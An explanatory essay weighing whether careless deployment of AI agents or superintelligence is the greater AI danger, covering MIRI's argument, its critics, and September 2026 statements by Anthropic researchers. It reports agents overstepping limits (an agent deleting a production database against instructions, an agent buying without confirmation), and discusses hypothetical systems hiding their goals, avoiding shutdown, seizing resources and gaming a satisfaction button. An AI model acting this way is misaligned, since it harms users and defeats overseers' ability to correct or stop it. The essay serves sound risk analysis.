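# Careless Deployment of AI Agents and Superintelligence: Two Accounts of the Main Danger from AI

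## What AI agents and superintelligence are, and how the dispute arose

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company database, so that it can take actions over many steps rather than only answer questions. A superintelligence is an AI system that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Many companies already run agents, but nobody has built a superintelligence. People who worry about AI disagree over which of the two should take priority. Supporters of the superintelligence view think the main danger is a future system that people can no longer correct or stop. Supporters of the deployment view think the main danger is that organisations are putting unready agents in charge of live systems today.

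### How an agent works

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find an hour next week when six colleagues are free, book a room and send the invitation. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a calendar on its own, so ordinary software gives it the manager's request (the goal) and a list of tools for reading calendars, listing free rooms, creating events and sending emails. The model outputs a request to use one of these tools, such as reading the six calendars. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. If everyone is free on Tuesday at ten but the only large room is taken, the booking tool returns an error, the software adds the error to the text, and the model might next request Wednesday at two. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing message or the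 software reaches a limit on steps.

The agent tried Wednesday without being told to, which is the kind of freedom the manager wanted. The agent's permissions set the outer limit of that freedom. They are the actions and data that its account technically allows, whatever its instructions say. The manager may have written "don't touch existing meetings", but if the account can edit all six calendars, nothing in the calendar system enforces that instruction. An agent that finds no free hour could delete somebody's appointment to make one. An account that can only create new events prevents this, however the model behaves.

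The distinction matters more for a production database, the live data on which a business runs, than for a calendar. The AI assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the incident in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* as an example of the gap between test scores and behaviour in use.

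Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require an agent to use tools and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed criteria they could check when choosing 30 products to catalogue. They required a system to do most of a task independently, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer (it can change things as well as look them up), and adapt to new tasks. They also note that the category matters for safety because an agent can act directly, for instance by running bad code it wrote, while a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output.

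Up to three companies may be involved with the meeting agent. The developer trained the model, the vendor sells the product, and the deployer, here the manager's employer, puts it to use. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the vendor is often a different firm from the developer. Deployment means using an agent on real systems, data or customers. Internal deployment means a developer using its own agents inside the company. An agent is immature when its reliability or safeguards fall short of what its task and permissions require, so the same agent can be ready to book rooms but far from ready to run the payroll.

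### Reliability and alignment

Rabanser and colleagues, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, divide an agent's reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (a limit on how severe its failures are). Average accuracy does not capture these properties.

To measure consistency, they run each task many times, score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the scores over tasks. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth is 90% accurate, and so is one that succeeds nine times in ten at every task. The first scores 1 for consistency, because every *p* is either 1 or 0, and the second scores 0.64. A deployer can learn which task the first agent fails and give it to a person, but the second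 agent may fail on any run of any task. To measure safety, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity when it does, and subtract the product from 1. They keep this number out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Alignment differs from reliability. It means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. An agent that confuses two time zones and books the wrong hour is unreliable, and better engineering may fix it. A misaligned agent might do its task without error every time but pursue a goal nobody wanted. Greater competence makes an agent more reliable but can make misalignment worse. In real incidents the two problems are often hard to tell apart, because both can lead to the same result, such as a deleted file.

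### Superintelligence and loss of control

Discussions of superintelligence usually involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine. The statistician Irving Good wrote in a 1960s paper that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophic risk, traces the modern concern about superintelligence to that paper. Bengio and colleagues treat a dramatic acceleration through self-improvement as one plausible course for the years to 2030, alongside a plateau and steady progress. Such an acceleration matters to the dispute mainly because it would give people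 less time to notice and correct a problem.

Loss of control is the outcome that the superintelligence view puts first, but official definitions of it differ. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a taxonomy for emergency response, is based on the distinction between these two cases, since a response plan is of little use if control cannot be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers any risk that people become unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

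If a company's engineers needed forty minutes to shut off a runaway agent, the European wording, read loosely, could cover the incident, but the stricter wording would not, because the engineers were still able to stop the agent. The stricter definition, under which people can no longer correct or stop the system, is the useful one here, because someone who counts incidents under the looser definition and then argues about extinction under the stricter one is discussing two different things.

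### The quarrel over near-term and long-term AI

The fear that machines will take control is older than computers. Alan Turing, on the one occasion when he raised the possibility, cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The present dispute took shape in the years after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2016 Baum described two groups of experts. One held that superintelligent machines might be decades or centuries away but could do so much damage that work on them should start at once. The other group thought this concern was speculative. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The problems people had in mind then were biased software, military robots and self-driving car accidents. In *Reconciliation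 Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the groups "futurists" and "presentists" and proposed to reconcile them.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happens much later, and that people working on today's problems could use the forecasting done by those concerned with the long term.

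*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) criticized how the terms "near-term" and "long-term" were used. It found writers defining "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is, sometimes within a single definition. It separated four dimensions: how capable the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. One of its examples shows how mixing these dimensions can obscure a disagreement. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now.

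The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI were already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Today's deployment view descends from this position but differs from it. The harms they listed were exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and concentrated power, and they thought that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do. Someone who holds the deployment view today can still think that AI agents are very capable.

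The statement that most people remember came out on 30 May. In one sentence, it called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The release also calls it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, which critics of the statement tended not to mention.

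Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that the idea of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) answered that the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong. In TIME that August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, suggested that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had said something similar four years earlier.

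By 2025 some of the critics had moved to a milder position. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making human-level or superhuman AI the sole focus, because existing models already need governing.

### Agents go to work

Almost none of this was about agents. For most of that decade, "near-term AI" meant software that sorted, recommended or recognised things, and by 2023 it also meant chatbots. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 24 came out or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, became popular in 2026 and soon raised security and alignment concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) connects these concerns to immature safety practices across the industry.

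AI agents became a concern for both camps. Staufer and colleagues note that researchers cite capable agents as a risk factor both for crises of accountability, where nobody answers for what a system did, and for loss of control. People on both sides, including the Anthropic staff who issued warnings in September 2026, now use companies' coding agents as evidence.

As of December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and other agents browse the web and make purchases for their users. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, a stricter standard than completing them often. In a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure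 at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that the share of American businesses using AI of any kind stayed between 17% and 20%. These figures can both be right because the surveys cover different populations and ask different questions, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports from a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers that agent use has risen sharply but most organisations still limit what agents may do alone.

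### Four questions in place of one

"Near-term versus long-term" describes this situation poorly because it combines four questions: when the harm comes, how large it is, whether people can undo it, and whether the organisation or the system is the main cause. These questions only partly overlap with Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. Three cases show that answering one question does not settle the others.

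| Case | When | How large | Can people undo it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database | It has happened | One company and its customers | Usually, given a separate backup | The organisation, which gave the agent permission to delete |
| Attackers use agents to break into networks | Attackers already use AI tools | From one firm up to critical infrastructure | Services yes, stolen data no | The attacker, with help from weak defences |
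| A system that nobody can stop | Not yet | Possibly everyone | No, or only at extreme cost | Disputed |

The old labels fit the first and third cases but not the cyberattack, which is near in time and may still be very large. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* extends the point to biology, arguing that an ill-intentioned expert needs only a model with strong biological skills to develop a new weapon, even if the model is mediocre at everything else. The size of a harm also doesn't determine whether people can undo it, since a nationwide outage may be over by evening, but one patient's medical file can't be made private again once it leaks.

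The cause is harder to identify than it looks in the table. Some organisation would still have built the system that nobody can stop, run it and given it access, perhaps only inside its own offices. A supporter of the deployment view can therefore count the third case too as careless deployment, on the largest scale. The other side replies that care would not have been enough. One test is to ask what a competent and cautious organisation would have done differently. In the database case, it would have given the agent an account without permission to delete and kept a backup that the agent could not reach. The two sides mainly disagree about whether any such precautions exist for a system much more capable than the people guarding it.

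## The case that superintelligence is the greater danger

Supporters of the superintelligence view think that nobody has such precautions yet. The best-known recent version of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* covers the same ground in an essay. The argument has five premises:

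1. Developers can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its makers intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.
4. A superintelligence in conflict with people would win.
5. People could not undo the first failure.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should expect the first superintelligence to end human control permanently. Some of the premises have much better support than others.

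### Whether anyone can build it

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop improving once it reaches human ability. In about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Computers also lack some of the brain's physical limits. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can add chips to a machine, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away.

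Go is a convenient example, though, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. A program can play itself millions of times and learn from each game, but nobody can run a drug trial or a peace negotiation millions of times. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because he finds the models' abilities more uneven and limited than company announcements suggest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), however, describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the automation of AI research.

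The claim that superintelligence will arrive soon depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges that claim with the superintelligence view's own reasoning. People have reason to fear a system more capable than they are, and Salib argues that an AI that could improve itself would have similar reason to fear the result. If nobody knows how to pass goals on reliably to a more capable system, the AI may not know either.

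A contributor to the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier* answers, rightly it seems, that once AI can do the research, its makers will have it do so. An AI's reluctance to improve itself would matter only if it could refuse or sabotage the work. The contributor also points out that in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous before it has worked out how to align a successor. So Salib's argument, if correct, could slow self-improvement, but people could still lose control of AI without any self-improvement.

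### Whether training gives a system the right goals

MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish meets this definition because, when an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another that leads to checkmate. Long tasks require the same persistence. A coding agent that gave up at the first error message could not finish a two-week job, so companies deliberately train agents to persist.

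Developers can't write a goal directly into a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and the score measures only behaviour. Suppose a company trains a support agent to leave customers satisfied, and measures satisfaction by a button that customers press at the end. Training might produce a system that aims at satisfied customers, or one that aims at presses of the button. The two would behave alike until the agent found a way to press the button itself, which only the second system would have reason to do.

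MIRI draws an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI separates the problem of choosing the right goal (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into a system (inner alignment), and considers inner alignment more fundamental.

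The analogy has an obvious weakness, because evolution had no foresight, while developers can choose the training data, test the result and train again. This seems to have worked tolerably well so far. Even the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned", and its worry is about future ones.

In the future, people would no longer be able to judge an AI's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. MIRI argues that this breaks down when the raters can't follow what they are rating. A rater can tell whether a summary of a news story is fair, but if no engineer understands a new chip design, the rater can only judge whether it looks good, and training will reward that. This seems a better reason for the premise than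 the story about sugar.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent system to develop decent goals without help. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

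Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He will accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. His preference may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if objective moral truths exist and would move anyone who fully grasped them, a good planner might not grasp them.

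He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, for instance, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns what is logically possible.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people forget this last point. They defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible, then go on as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection and that alignment is therefore very unlikely. The criticism is fair. The thesis removes one reason for reassurance, but the probability of a bad outcome has to come from the argument about training.

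### Would a general intelligence question an absurd command?

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself. Ken Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They describe the fear as one of a system that carries out a harmless request so single-mindedly that it deceives people, seizes resources and removes anyone who interferes. Chess engines do follow their goal that literally, but they operate in a closed world where the goal never changes and every situation is a legal position.

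A general system has to cope with situations that nobody planned for. When a person's plan keeps failing, the person can ask whether the obstacle is technical or the plan itself makes no sense. Archer and Suhendra regard this ability as part of pursuing a goal in the real world, so on their view a system with it would question an absurd command, and a system without it is not truly general. They put today's language models in the second group and call them "plot extenders", which continue a course of action from the text so far and can't judge the whole course absurd.

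Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to get the waiting list down to zero. A system that takes this literally deletes the list. The general intelligence Archer and Suhendra describe would realise that the manager wants the patients treated, and would check with the manager.

The standard reply is that an agent can understand the purpose of a command without caring about it. A tax adviser may know exactly why a legislature passed a rule and use that knowledge to find a way around it. In Bostrom's terms, a system can predict what the manager wants, but whether it acts on that prediction depends on its final goals. An agent that understood the manager perfectly but had some other goal could use its understanding to make the deletion look like a success.

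Archer and Suhendra also argue against a version of the argument that MIRI no longer puts first. MIRI thinks developers are "extremely far" from being able to make wishes that a superintelligence would grant too literally. It worries instead that training could accidentally produce a goal nobody asked for, even if the manager worded the command perfectly.

Archer and Suhendra might answer that a reflective system would question that accidental goal too, and drop it as pointless. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* shows what they would have to prove. If aliens offered a clever person a fortune to make as many paperclips as possible, that person could plan the job very well without seeing any point in paperclips. A system that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to plan the job equally well, unless a defect in its ability to reflect keeps it from seeing that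 the goal is pointless and also makes it a worse planner. Archer and Suhendra need that exception to hold, and their evidence for it is how people think. But people call a plan absurd by comparing it with other things they care about. A system would compare its goal with whatever else training had given it to care about, which might not include human welfare.

Another difficulty is the phrase "truly general". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman skill in some areas with mistakes that few humans would make. Such a system might break into any network in the world without checking whether its task made sense. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right about language models, their argument gives little reason to think such a system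 would be less dangerous, and they accept that it poses risks.

### Resources, shutdown and who would win

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same things. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, if it becomes more capable and if it has more computers. The same conditions help a system that makes paperclips or one that manages a pension fund. Each has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without an instinct for survival, because being switched off would get in the way of its goal.

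Even a modest goal can give a system reason to acquire more resources. A system that had to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check and recheck the count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued. Bostrom notes that the goal has to extend some way into the future, and that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding. An agent that books a room and stops has little reason to resist being switched off afterwards. The premise therefore applies best to agents with long, open-ended tasks, which are also the agents that companies most want to build.

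MIRI argues that a superintelligence would win because it would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. Such scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but answers that they could plan and simulate at length so that they need few real tests, as designers of space probes do.

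MIRI also compares humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. MIRI expects companies to give AI much of that access, because an AI without it isn't worth much, and expects a hostile system to hide its intentions until it could strike. This is plausible, but no experiment on existing systems can confirm it, and there is less evidence for this premise than for the one about training.

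Some optimists argue that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners because, under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking what the other side has.

Losing such a conflict could mean extinction, though not necessarily. A system indifferent to people might use the land, energy and materials that they live on, or remove them as possible rivals. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He added, as quoted by Axios, that "most people could die". He treats mass death as a possible result of losing control, so the likelihood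 of each has to be estimated separately.

### Only one try

Engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and later bridges are better. MIRI argues that engineers cannot rely on this with superintelligence, because the first system able to take over might do so before anyone can learn from the failure.

MIRI thinks practice on weaker systems helps less than one would hope, because those systems have no real opportunity to take over. It compares testing them to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. Bostrom describes the same problem, that a system might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal.

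Researchers can practise on what Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes as "model organisms", small experiments in which they deliberately produce misalignment in a real model and then try to cure it, as biologists use fruit flies. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that this would be enough if superintelligence turned out to be fairly easy to keep correctable and progress were slow enough for the lessons of such experiments to carry over. The idea of a single critical try would then not really apply. In an online discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter guessed that three years of work on nearly human-level systems would make a takeover look a third as likely.

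That is a guess, but the premise does depend on speed. It is strongest if systems go from harmless to unstoppable within months, and much weaker if people have years with systems that are dangerous but still containable.

The premise also explains why Yudkowsky and Soares do not think careful companies would prevent a catastrophe. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing one. They add that real companies would probably blunder even if it could be done safely, and cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as evidence that companies can cut corners and still succeed commercially. So they agree with much of what critics say about corporate carelessness.

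### What Anthropic researchers said in September 2026

The argument reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within two days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

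In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think "it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He also wrote that he heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press. This is testimony about what his colleagues believe. It includes no probability, and "could" is compatible with a very small one.

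His complaint about the companies was also narrower than many people thought. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call their safety work fake, only inadequate for the pressure it was under. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to. He had worked there for four months and left before any of his shares vested, which is relevant to whether such warnings serve commercial interests.

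Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but said that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from existing models low, but was concerned about later systems that improve themselves.

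The fear Coxon described among his colleagues covered the period to the end of the decade, a little over three years, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account of the mood inside AI companies. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Marks was speaking for himself and thinks researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter shows that the worry is common,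 but not how likely the signatories think extinction is.

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan deserves more weight than his estimate of the odds. He runs the team that would have the plan, so he is in a good position to know that it doesn't exist, but his job gives him no similar authority on the odds of something that has never happened.

### Counting expected deaths

Supporters of the superintelligence view often argue that even a small chance of extinction should outweigh harms that are certain but limited. They multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of deaths it would cause. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction comes to 820 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance comes to 820,000.

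The expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes. A 10% risk means a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that nobody does. The calculation leaves out future generations, and people who count them get far larger totals.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability. Airlines can work out crash rates from millions of flights, but nobody has built a superintelligence. The Next Web points out that personal probabilities for unprecedented events "are not measurements", and that some serious researchers put the probability in this case at effectively zero. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* urges readers to take the Anthropic researchers seriously but calls their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

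The estimates also shift with the wording of the question. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified loss of control as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen through one cause than through all causes combined, so the two answers don't form a consistent forecast.

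The estimates also refer to different outcomes. *Varieties of Doom* criticises "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe from AI, for combining different outcomes and causes. Axios lists an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, of a 10–20% chance of extinction next to one of 25% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which may include many outcomes short of extinction.

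Those who consider superintelligence the greater danger reply that governments have to decide how to treat the risk even if nobody puts a number on it. A government that ignores superintelligence is acting as if the risk were negligible, and it has no statistics to support that either. The argument also holds if the estimate is much too high, since dividing a 10% estimate by a thousand still leaves 820,000 expected deaths.

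This argument works against anyone who treats the risk as zero, but it is less convincing as a way to rank dangers. A disaster certain to kill 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as a one-in-82,000 chance of extinction, and nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in 82,000 or one in 8 million. If estimates can be that imprecise, almost any imaginable route to extinction outranks almost any harm that has happened.

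The numbers are a little easier to judge in terms of the premises. Suppose that extinction happens if and only if all five premises hold, and that each premise gets a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The overall risk is then the five probabilities multiplied together. The last column gives the probability each premise would need if all five were equally likely.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Probability needed for each premise |
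|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4 billion | 98% |
| 10% | 820 million | 63% |
| 1% | 82 million | 40% |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 16% |

MIRI's research leaders put the risk above 90% if governments do not step in, so they have to be nearly certain of every premise. Such certainty is hard to justify for the claims about who would win and about having only one try. Someone can reach 10% by thinking each premise somewhat more likely than not. To reach 0.01%, a sceptic has to doubt all five strongly or be almost sure that one is false. Newport, for example, would have to be almost sure that language models will not become superintelligent. A figure of 10% is not extreme for someone who finds the argument plausible but unproven, though this does not show that it is correct.

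Agreeing on the probability would not settle what to work on first, because that depends on how far the work would lower it. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, but a research programme that left it at 10% would save none. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would succeed in time, so it asks for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If governments won't agree to a halt and the research fails as MIRI expects, nobody will have found a way to reduce the 820 million expected deaths.

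## The case that careless deployment of AI agents is the greater danger

People who consider careless deployment the greater danger start from harms that people already know how to reduce. Suppose a letting agency connects an AI agent to its rent accounts and allows it to charge late fees and send arrears notices. One month the bank switches from the British date format to the American one. The agent reads a payment made on 3 April as one made on 4 March, concludes that April's rent is missing, and sends notices to several hundred tenants who have paid.

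The argument for putting such failures first has five premises: agents fail in ways that are hard to predict; organisations give them permissions that turn errors into damage; the people who decide to deploy them don't bear the full consequences; the harms are already happening, repeatedly; and ordinary engineering and accountability would prevent most of them. The strong form of the deployment view also includes the claim that superintelligence isn't a realistic prospect. The moderate form is only that present harms deserve priority.

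### How an error turns into damage

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a reliable agent should be able to handle small changes, such as a different date format, reordered data fields, or a request that says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Across the 15 models they tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their examples of failures in real use include OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

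The damage from an error depends mostly on how the agent is deployed. If the letting agency's agent handles 50,000 cases a year and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, it will make 50 a year. If it can only draft notices, a clerk has to delete 50 bad drafts, but if it can also send them, 50 tenants receive demands for money they don't owe. The developer has most influence over the error rate, but the agency decides how many cases the agent handles, what it may do and whether anyone checks its work. This is the main reason for focusing first on the organisation that deploys the agent.

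Permissions also tend to grow. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way people in an organisation get so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, Schneier (2016) applied the idea to computer security, using the example of a 2014 plane crash in which the pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs.

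The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied it to AI. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger describes companies that let a model's output trigger consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and then skip human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Rehberger is mainly concerned with attackers who hide instructions in text that an agent reads, but the letting agency could stop checking its notices even without an attacker. After six months of correct notices, it might give the clerk who used to check them other work. Rehberger's account is an experienced observer's diagnosis and doesn't show how many companies behave like this.

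### Who pays, and who could have prevented it

Suppose each of the 50 errors costs £800 in wrongful fees, lost time and legal advice. The total is £40,000, of which the tenants bear £35,000. The agent saves the agency £30,000 in wages, so the agency ends the year £25,000 ahead, but the agency and its tenants together are £10,000 worse off. A clerk who caught nine errors in ten for £10,000 a year would turn that joint loss into a joint gain of £16,000. But the agency's own gain would fall to £19,500, so it has a financial reason not to hire the clerk.

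Courts could change this by making the agency pay. An AIhub article describes an "accountability vacuum" around agents, because the usual way of finding fault, by identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting a breach to an injury, depends on human actors and traceable causes. That seems too pessimistic in the case of the letting agency, which plainly sent the notices. The argument is more convincing when agents from several firms act on one another's output and nobody can tell which went wrong first.

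The people who choose a company's AI agents are often not the people who have to work with them. The magazine Internal Auditor reported in April 2026 that senior managers often impose AI tools and that basic controls are lapsing as organisations rush to keep up.

The best case that these harms are preventable comes from Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who isn't very worried about them. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), he recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving a worker or a program access only to what the job requires. He thinks it works better for agents than for people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access to many things, but a company can run a separate copy of an agent for each task, in a sealed-off computing environment holding only the files for that task. Programmers already protect against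 one another's mistakes in other ways too: they keep old versions so they can undo changes, run automatic tests, have an experienced colleague review the code, and may release a change to 1% of users first.

Lee also observes that banks and hospitals could already move much faster with less oversight but mostly choose not to, because people who approve a bad decision can lose their jobs or end up in court. If so, careless deployment should be concentrated where decision-makers face little penalty for mistakes, which makes it more likely at the letting agency than at a large bank.

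### The older argument about "dumb AI"

The argument predates the current generation of agents. Evan Zimmerman, the founder of a genomics software company and a venture capital firm, wrote in VentureBeat that the biggest risk was AI that is too dumb, because companies were deploying it "before it is fully baked". His examples were a recruitment tool that Amazon withdrew for sexism, facial recognition that led police to arrest the wrong people, and hospital software that was often wrong about sepsis. He argued that engineers tested a technique where errors were tolerable and then used it where they weren't.

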